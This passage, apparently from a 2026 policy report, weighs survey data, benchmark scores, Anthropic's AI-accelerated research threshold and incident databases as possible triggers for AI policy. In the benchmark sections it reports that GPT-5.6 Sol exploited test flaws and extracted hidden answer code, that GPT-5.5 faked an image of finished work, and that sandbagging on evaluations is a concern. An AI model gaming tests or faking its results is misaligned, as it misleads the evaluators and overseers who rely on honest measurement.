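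On October 19, 2026, the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The reported share was 24.6 percent before the change, then 24.2 percent and 25.0 percent after it. Earlier figures had moved by more than that from one survey to the next, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

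Estimates of AI use also depend on whom a survey asks and how it weights the responses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights each business by its number of employees, which raises the share using AI because large firms use it more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals about generative AI at work. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

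| Whose use | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, each counted once | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18 percent |
| US businesses, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 percent |
| Individuals in the US, at work | November 2025 | 41 percent |
| Executives' firms in four countries | Published in February 2026 | 69 percent |

The employment-weighted figure is the most useful of these for a jobs trigger because it comes closest to measuring how many workers AI could affect.

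The Census survey also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9 percent expected to at the start of 2025, and about the same share were using it by the end of June. Earlier forecasts were less accurate. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected use to grow by more than 25 percent over six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent did by the second quarter of 2026. A trigger based on expected use could take effect up to six months earlier than one based on actual use, as long as businesses don't change their plans when a much better model comes out.

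### From use to lost jobs

The share of businesses using AI is a poor guide to when they will cut jobs. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease. Two years later, the share using AI had more than tripled, partly because the question about AI use was broader, but 2.3 percent reported an increase in employment, 2.0 percent a decrease, and 95.7 percent no change.

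Yotzov and colleagues found the same pattern among executives. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment over the previous three years, but on average they expected AI to reduce it by 0.7 percent over the next three. Employees expected a rise of 0.5 percent. If the executives are right, a trigger based on AI use would activate years before the job losses, which would suit training programs and savings accounts that take years to produce benefits. It would be too early for unemployment benefits, and if the employees are right, it would be a false alarm.

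A yes-or-no question about AI use also becomes less informative as more businesses answer yes. A business that drafts one email a week with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its whole claims department, so once nearly all businesses say yes, the figure can no longer show increases in use.

### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies have much more detailed data. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies what people do with Claude by O*NET task, and separates work that Claude does on its own from work it does with a person. The observed exposure scores come from this data. An AI company could compile such figures within days, so the publication lag depends mostly on how often it chooses to publish. Anthropic had published four Economic Index reports by March 2026.

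These data cover only Anthropic's customers. If a bank moved its customer service from Claude to a competitor's model, measured exposure would fall even though AI was doing just as much of the work. Claude is also especially popular for programming, which is partly why programmers are at the top of the list. Massenkoff and McCrory found no cases of Claude authorizing drug refills, but pharmacies might be using another company's system for that.

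Payment records have a similar limit. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, when the Census survey estimated that about 24 percent used AI. Its chart appears to use data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may be quicker than other businesses to buy software. Combining records from several AI companies would reduce these distortions, but the companies would have a reason to stop sharing their records if the results could trigger a tax on them.

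### What the measurement bills would add

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which four senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would fill several of these gaps. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, sets these deadlines, counted from the day it becomes law:

| Measure | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New or better AI questions in five federal surveys | 12 months |
| Layoff notices that say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses | Notices issued after 12 months |
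| Statistics on how workers move between at least 15 occupations | 18 months |

The new questions would cover the kind of AI, how often people use it and which tasks it affects, so they would distinguish using AI for an occasional email from automating a claims department. The layoff notice requirement would apply nationwide, but employers could comply with a good-faith estimate, and New York's experience suggests that many would leave AI out of their notices. The bill would also set up a voluntary program for AI companies to share anonymized usage data, with statistics at least every six months. It would forbid using the data for regulatory enforcement, to encourage companies to join.

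The AI DATA Act would make the existing surveys more likely to continue. It would require the Census Bureau to ask about AI adoption and its effects on the workforce every quarter for ten years, according to Senator Mark Kelly's office (*Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*). The Bureau already asks about AI use more often than quarterly, but it has asked about employment effects only twice. Erika McEntarfer, whom President Trump dismissed as commissioner of labor statistics, supports the bill and says the country spends "virtually nothing on measuring [AI's] impact on workers and the economy".

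The AWARE Act, a House bill with a slower timetable, would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics start collecting data on AI's effects on hiring, wages and hours within 18 months, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*. A House committee approved it in June 2026 by 19 votes to 14. All these bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

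A new survey question takes time to become an indicator. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) shows that the latest set of extra AI questions ran from November 17, 2025, to February 8, 2026, and that the answers were available by May 7. One set of answers cannot show a change, so a trigger needs at least two, preferably from the same season. If the PREPARE Act became law on January 2, 2027, and the Bureau used the full year it is allowed, the first complete 12-week round would end in late March 2028. The first comparison with a year earlier would come in the spring of 2029, more than two years after enactment. That comparison would require the wording to stay the same between rounds, and the Bureau reworded its "any business function" question after 11 months.

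The statistics on moves between occupations would take longer, with the first due in July 2028. After that, the Bureau would have to publish only one quarter's figures each fiscal year. The requirement would expire at the start of 2031, so a trigger based on these statistics might have only three or four readings.

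## Capability benchmarks and task-length measurements

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that measures what an AI model can do, so its results don't depend on businesses adopting the model or workers losing their jobs. The transmission lag is close to zero, because a more capable model gets a higher score the first time someone tests it. Testers often score a new model within weeks of its release, whereas the survey questions proposed in Congress could not support a comparison with the previous year until 2029.

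Some delay remains because a company can use a model internally for months before outsiders test it, and the testers then need time to run the tasks and check the results. Once the best models pass almost every task in a benchmark, further progress is difficult to measure until someone builds a harder one.

### From internal use to a published score

A benchmark score describes a model and has no reference period, so the simplest measure of its publication lag is the time between the model's release and the score's publication. METR updates its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as it tests new models, and logs there when it added each score.

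| Model | Public release | Score in METR's log | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | August 6, 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | February 3, 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 24, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 25 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 5, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 15 days |

GPT-5 had a score at release because METR tested it before deployment, as METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were released six days apart, but METR published their scores 46 days apart. Gemini 3 Pro went without a score for 77 days, long enough for time horizons to grow by a factor of about 1.6 if they double every 3.6 months.

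An evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. Staff first connect the model to software that lets it use tools, and adjust the setup on a few practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each test task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take a day, but something often breaks and staff have to restart them. Reviewers then check for runs in which the model cheated.

METR doesn't promise to test every model. In May 2026 it had no score for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A trigger based on METR's scores would therefore need either a second tester or an agreement requiring METR to test the leading models.

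The time between internal use and release is harder to establish, because companies rarely publish when their staff start using a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is an exception. It dates the first internal use of an early version to February 24, 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on April 7. METR added a score on May 8, 73 days after that first use. OpenAI announced o3 and some of its benchmark scores on December 20, 2024, but didn't release it until April 16, 2025, 117 days later. METR's score for o3 appeared on the day of release, so measuring from release would show no delay.

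The months before a model's release matter little for a trigger meant to help displaced workers, because employers can't replace workers with a model they can't yet buy. Those months matter much more for a rule about risks inside an AI company, such as AI speeding up the company's own research. Outsiders seldom get to study that stage. METR did so for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

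### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. For some tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

METR then records how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100 percent for short tasks to near zero for long ones. The curve can be written as

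p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent, so h is the time horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish much faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success at every task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

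A threshold in hours would depend on how METR calculates human completion times. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler calculated that including them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because a failed attempt is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. The choice of tasks matters even more. The METR staff note of January 2026 reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen.

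### Why the error range widens

A test can measure a model's horizon precisely only if it has many tasks that the model sometimes fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are 20 that take people 8 hours each, and the odds of success halve each time task length doubles (b = 1 in the formula). The estimated horizon then depends on how many of the 20 the model passes.

| Tasks passed | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
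|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 45 percent | 6.5 hours |
| 11 of 20 | 55 percent | 9.8 hours |
| 17 of 20 | 85 percent | 45 hours |
| 19 of 20 | 95 percent | 152 hours |

Two more successes raise the estimated horizon by a factor of 1.5 in the middle of the range, but by a factor of 3.4 near the top. Near the top, the horizon (the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent) is also far longer than the longest task, so the estimate depends on how steeply the curve falls where there are no data. If the odds of success fell to a quarter with each doubling of task length, 19 successes would imply a horizon of 35 hours instead of 152.

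METR's published ranges widened as models improved. The usual error is a factor of about 2 in each direction, according to the staff note. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to METR's progress report for February (2026), people had done most of the tasks behind the original horizons in 8 hours or less. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

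Cheating can make time-horizon estimates much more uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the figures robust. A trigger set at 24 hours would have fired under the two alternative counting rules but not under METR's usual one.

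### The November 2026 results

METR's update of November 20, 2026, added harder tasks that take people much longer. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Their estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months, is more reliable than any single horizon because it comes from many models whose horizons span several orders of magnitude. A law could set its threshold on the doubling time, but confirming a change in the trend would take several new models.

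The update's title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, so human performance no longer shows how much further the models could go. Another is that computers can't check the answers to some important work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Such tasks can reveal weaknesses that coding tests miss, but experts have to read and score each attempt, which lengthens the publication lag.

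Harder tests also take longer to build. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 100 hours would require 10,000 hours of skilled work, or about five years for one full-time employee. If the finished test were reliable up to 100 hours, models that start at 27 hours and double their task length every 3.6 months would reach its limit in less than seven months. A trigger that has to last several years would therefore need a procedure for moving from one version of a test to the next. METR also corrects old scores, as it did in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its calculations.

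### The Remote Labor Index

A test of paid freelance work may be a better guide to effects on jobs than a test of software tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, partly to inform policy. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, for which the original professionals received more than $140,000 in total. The score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

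| Score published | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 percent |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17 percent |
| July 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1 percent (later 15.8) |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 percent |

DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a Chinese news item, gives the date of the July score. Anthropic published the November score when it released Fable 5.2, in a table that also listed about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Based on these scores, a trigger at 10 percent would have fired on July 1 and a trigger at 25 percent on November 9, a little over four months later.

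Those are publication dates, and AI may have passed each threshold earlier. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, had access to Claude Fable 5.1 before its release and posted a score for it on a different index on September 1. If Fable 5.1 could do a quarter of the freelance projects by then, the 25 percent trigger would have been about ten weeks late.

Because new scores come out at irregular intervals, the best score can also jump past several thresholds at once. Triggers at 25, 30 and 40 percent would all have fired on November 9. If a law had tied these triggers to three stages of preparation, each meant to begin after the previous one finished, all three would have had to start that day.

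The first score for Fable 5 was provisional because US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6 percent, so the testers could safely publish a result above 10 percent. A trigger set at 16 percent would have fired on the provisional score, but the later score was 15.8 percent. Sampling error also matters with only 240 projects. If they were a random sample of freelance work, a score of 10 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

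Automated grading would be faster but could cause false alarms. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge whose scores agreed with human scores for earlier models but were far too high for newer ones. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8 percent, while human judges gave them 6.3 and 8.3 percent. Either automated score would have set off the 10 percent trigger. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished room, which a judge could discover only by opening the crude 3D model underneath. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its scores could help decide which models people should grade first.

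Part of the rise by July came from a better test setup. The testers gave each model up to 24 hours per project and added a second AI agent to criticize the work before submission. They also raised the budget for Fable 5 to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Freezing the setup in law would make scores easier to compare over time, but the scores would increasingly understate what customers could get from the models. A law could instead require testers to retest an older model whenever they change the setup, which would show how much of a rise came from the change.

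A confirmation window makes less sense for these scores than for unemployment, because unemployment can rise briefly and fall again, while the best score on record can only go up unless someone corrects it. A second group of judges could confirm a result within weeks, whereas waiting for another model to pass 10 percent might have delayed the July trigger by months. Because the best score won't fall on its own, the law would need a different indicator, or a fixed end date, to switch the policy off.

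### Annual reports

Governments often learn about benchmark results from annual reports, which appear long after the tests. Stanford University's AI Index usually comes out in April and mostly covers the previous calendar year. A result from December 2025 would be four months old when the 2026 edition appeared and 16 months old when the 2027 edition replaced that one. At METR's doubling time, horizons grow by a factor of about 22 in 16 months.

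A trigger that used the best Remote Labor Index score in a report with a cutoff of December 31, 2025, would have relied on a figure below 3 percent throughout 2026. By the time Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, the trigger would have failed to register that scores had passed both the 10 and 25 percent thresholds. Annual reports are useful for checking trends across many tests, but a trigger should take its figures directly from the testers.

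### Does a high score mean that jobs are at risk?

The main objection to these triggers is that a score doesn't show whether anyone is using the model or has lost work because of it. The best Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year, yet US unemployment was still only 4.0 percent at the end of that period. Tests can also overstate how well a model does ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two had the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index. This is consistent with Naam's finding about real work at OpenAI and Google.

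A rough calculation shows why AI use might lag behind benchmark scores and then rise quickly. The 240 freelance projects cost a little over $580 each on average. If a client spent the full $150 on every attempt by Fable 5, and 15.8 percent of attempts were good enough, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than hiring a professional. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, it would cost about $360. The break-even success rate is about 26 percent. The need to check the work would raise that figure, though it would be lower for clients who give AI only the projects it does well. Either way, a rise from 2.5 to 16 percent might have little effect on freelancers' jobs, while a rise from 16 to 41 percent could have a large one.

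A tax triggered by high scores could also lead companies to delay outside testing or train their models to do badly on the tests. METR already looks for signs of deliberate underperformance, and its automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it conclude that the model was probably not doing this. That review requires access to the model's reasoning, which a company facing a tax might refuse.

Supporters can reply that a score gives earlier notice because it doesn't depend on adoption. In the example of the claims clerks, layoffs begin a year after the laboratory finishes training the model. A score published two months after training ended would give the government ten months to replace old benefit computers and write the rules for payments. This would shorten the delivery lag when the layoffs came, and the government would have better computers even if they never did.

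## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. It based this determination on a forecast, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Unemployment rates and benchmark scores, by contrast, can trigger a policy only after someone has measured them.

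### Doubling the pace of progress

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document describing how the company will handle catastrophic risks from its models. The worry is that as AI does more of the research, it could improve faster than people can check it. As Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which Anthropic used in November, is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress.

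A doubling means "as much progress in one year" as two years would bring at the baseline pace. The baseline takes account of both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it recorded before AI gave such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

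Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Suppose better algorithms and growth in training compute each contribute half of progress at the baseline. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

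(3 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2.

Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling progress with the same compute takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times the labor, or perhaps ten once the easiest discoveries are gone. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

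A trigger set at a doubling of researchers' output would therefore fire much earlier than one set at a doubling of progress. But output per researcher is hard to measure, and surveys are a weak substitute. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was too small and the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

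Allowing an expectation to count means the threshold can be met sooner. If the pace of progress doubled overnight, the past year's progress would be only 1.5 times the baseline after six months and would take a full year to reach twice the baseline. A forecast could meet the threshold on the day the pace doubled, or earlier.

Meeting the threshold does not stop development. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to stop training at certain thresholds unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. Under the current policy, Anthropic would instead record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems, a plan it calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic also plans security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports with external review. It recommends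 stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. On November 10, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, so the delivery lag is unknown.

### From the August report to the November filing

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report* notes that it covered February 24 to July 15. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup below a factor of 2. It was less confident of this than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

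The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that they had not. Anthropic had told the public that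 the models had not crossed the threshold, without saying that it was a close call.

On the same day, METR published its broader assessment of conditions in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

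The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

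The best estimate of 1.9 was close enough to the threshold of 2 that informed people could reach different conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, wrote on November 6 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The November 10 determination does not contradict that judgment, because it concerns Anthropic's expected progress across future models.

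Anthropic disclosed the determination in the paperwork for its stock market listing. In the original filing on October 26, it warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterwards. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It filed Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 10. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

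| Fact | Starting date | Publication | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's view of its models up to July 15 | July 15 | August 14 | 30 days |
| METR's view that those models might have crossed the threshold | July 15 | November 5 | 113 days |
| METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled | October 29 (end of METR's work) | November 5 | 7 days |
| Anthropic's determination | After the November 2 filing | November 10 | 8 days at most |
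| Forecasts behind the determination | Unknown | None by December 5 | No end date |

METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, or 113 days. The table omits the longest delay, which came before anyone had a result to publish. The faster pace began in about October 2025, and an outside estimate of it came roughly a year later.

The wait in November was short largely because of the share sale. Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth about $58 billion to $64 billion, and US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in share-sale filings. The wait can be longer under Anthropic's own policy, which requires risk reports every three to six months, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. If the next report appears six months after August's, the public could wait seven months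 to read about a change that happened just after July 15. Time horizons would grow almost fourfold in that time.

### Evidence without a publication date

Redaction did little to delay METR's conclusions, which came out a week after the work ended, but it kept some of the supporting evidence from being published. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR kept the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

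The evidence METR could not discuss included "forecasts of metrics for future models", the kind of evidence Anthropic relied on five days later. Cotra notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current acceleration. Outsiders therefore can't properly check the forecast or the cause of the acceleration, and the threshold depends on both.

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the missing details could help rival developers move faster. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to the company about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White added that the material was commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding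 it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason has some merit. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help competitors cause the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to warn about. But this argument is much weaker against confidential disclosure to a government agency that builds no models. The company also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would be dangerous to release.

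An earlier review shows that outside scrutiny need not lead to redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. The reviewers had worked only from the internal report, without the wider access METR had for its November assessment. A company may also be least willing to publish the most informative evidence.

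### Re-testing intervals and warning margins

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a company tests its models only occasionally, they could reach a dangerous level of capability between tests, so early frameworks set a maximum interval between tests and a warning level below the dangerous one. They often measured the interval in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

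| Framework | When to test again | Margin below the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After a 4-fold rise in effective compute, and every three months | 6-fold in effective compute |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | After a 2-fold rise or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After a 6-fold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) | An adequate buffer, with no figure |
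| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a 4-fold rise, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | No figure |

All three companies have since revised these documents, but the figures show how the interval between tests can use up part of the safety margin. Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, a model just below the warning level could gain a factor of 4 before its next test, leaving a factor of 1.5 in which to prepare safeguards.

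A margin that is adequate at one pace of growth can be too small at a faster one. If effective compute grows 10-fold a year, it grows about 3.2-fold in six months, well within a 6-fold margin. If the pace doubles, it grows 10-fold in six months, and a model could pass both the warning level and the dangerous level between two tests. Testing after every 4-fold rise in effective compute would adjust for this automatically, because the interval between tests would shrink from 7.2 months to 3.6. But the company has to make its own estimate of effective compute, and improvements in algorithms are the hardest part to estimate.

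Anthropic's research threshold is a warning level, which is why METR could consider it plausibly crossed and still call the risk of catastrophe low. OpenAI set a much higher threshold in its April 2025 framework. Its "critical" level for self-improvement required either a superhuman AI researcher or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If confirming that pace took three months, a company would meanwhile make as much progress as it would have made in 15 months at the 2024 pace.

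It is uncertain how much extra time Anthropic's lower threshold provides. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that happened, a government would have months to respond, and the six-month interval between risk reports would use up much of that time.

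### What a government could build on the threshold

Such a trigger is good enough to start inexpensive preparations. A law could require a developer to notify the government within a week of deciding that it has met its threshold, keep the supporting data, and show the forecasts to officials in confidence. If the forecast proved wrong, some staff time would have been wasted. The government would also learn of the decision without relying on a share sale to make it public.

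A tax, a fine or a compulsory pause would need a more reliable trigger. Anthropic holds the data, makes the forecast and decides whether the threshold has been met. It can also change the policy, as it did with its pledge to stop training. Its candor so far may depend on the answer having few consequences for it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises the company for voluntarily disclosing a lot of information, some of it alarming. A company facing a penalty at a factor of 2 would have an incentive to report 1.9, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how far it could move the estimate through its choice of method.

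According to White's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. To make the limit enforceable, the law would have to specify the baseline, the benchmarks and who does the measuring. It would also have to cover every leading developer, since Anthropic's threshold doesn't show how fast its competitors are moving.

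Staffing would be manageable. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at all 12 companies with such frameworks would take about 1,300 person-weeks a year, or fewer than 30 full-time staff, although people with the right skills are scarce. Access would be harder to secure. METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, even though the company had consented to the assessment.

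## Incident databases and mandatory incident reports

A count of AI incidents records harm that has already happened, or nearly happened, so it doesn't depend on a forecast or on how well a test reflects real work. Public databases collect incidents mainly from press reports and are far from complete for recent months. California and the European Union require some AI companies to report serious incidents to an authority, as does New York from January 2027. The authority may learn of an incident within days, but the public waits up to a year for an anonymized summary.

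### How an incident enters the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, relies on human editors. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, actual harm or a near miss, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. If the database already covers the event, the editor attaches the document to the existing record. Otherwise the editor creates a new record with the date of the event, not the date of entry.

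An incident enters the AI Incident Database after two delays. The first, which the database's *Apps and Summaries* page calls the "reporting lag", runs from the event to the first published report about it. The second runs from that report to the new record, and depends on what the editors have time to research. Together they can last years. For example, editors created a record in mid-2026 of an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

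*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists, with their dates, the 148 records that editors added between May and July 2026. Only 38 percent describe events from those months.

| Date of the incident | Records added from May to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 56 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

Because each record goes under the date of the event, late additions keep raising the totals for past months. Atherton's roundup at the start of February listed 13 incidents for January 2026. The next roundup, in May, added at least nine more, and the August one added another seven, which brought January's total to at least 29, more than double the first count. The count for a month that has just ended will therefore be low even if incidents are happening at the usual rate.

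A trigger could instead use the number of records added each quarter, which never changes afterwards. But that number depends on the editors' work as much as on the harm. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election in June 2026, Atherton searched the local press and worked backward, which produced a cluster of Kosovan records, some of them for incidents in 2025. According to Atherton, editors added 101 records from August to October 2025, then 108, 109 and 148 in the next three quarters. From the second quarter to the fourth, additions rose by 37 percent, while the number of incidents that had happened in the same quarter fell from 62 to 56. A trigger set at a 30 percent rise in additions would have fired, with no sign that AI was causing more harm.

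### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD runs a much faster system, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. They check each article separately and merge events that look alike. The system runs every day on events from one to four days earlier, so it adds less than a week to the time the press took to report the event.

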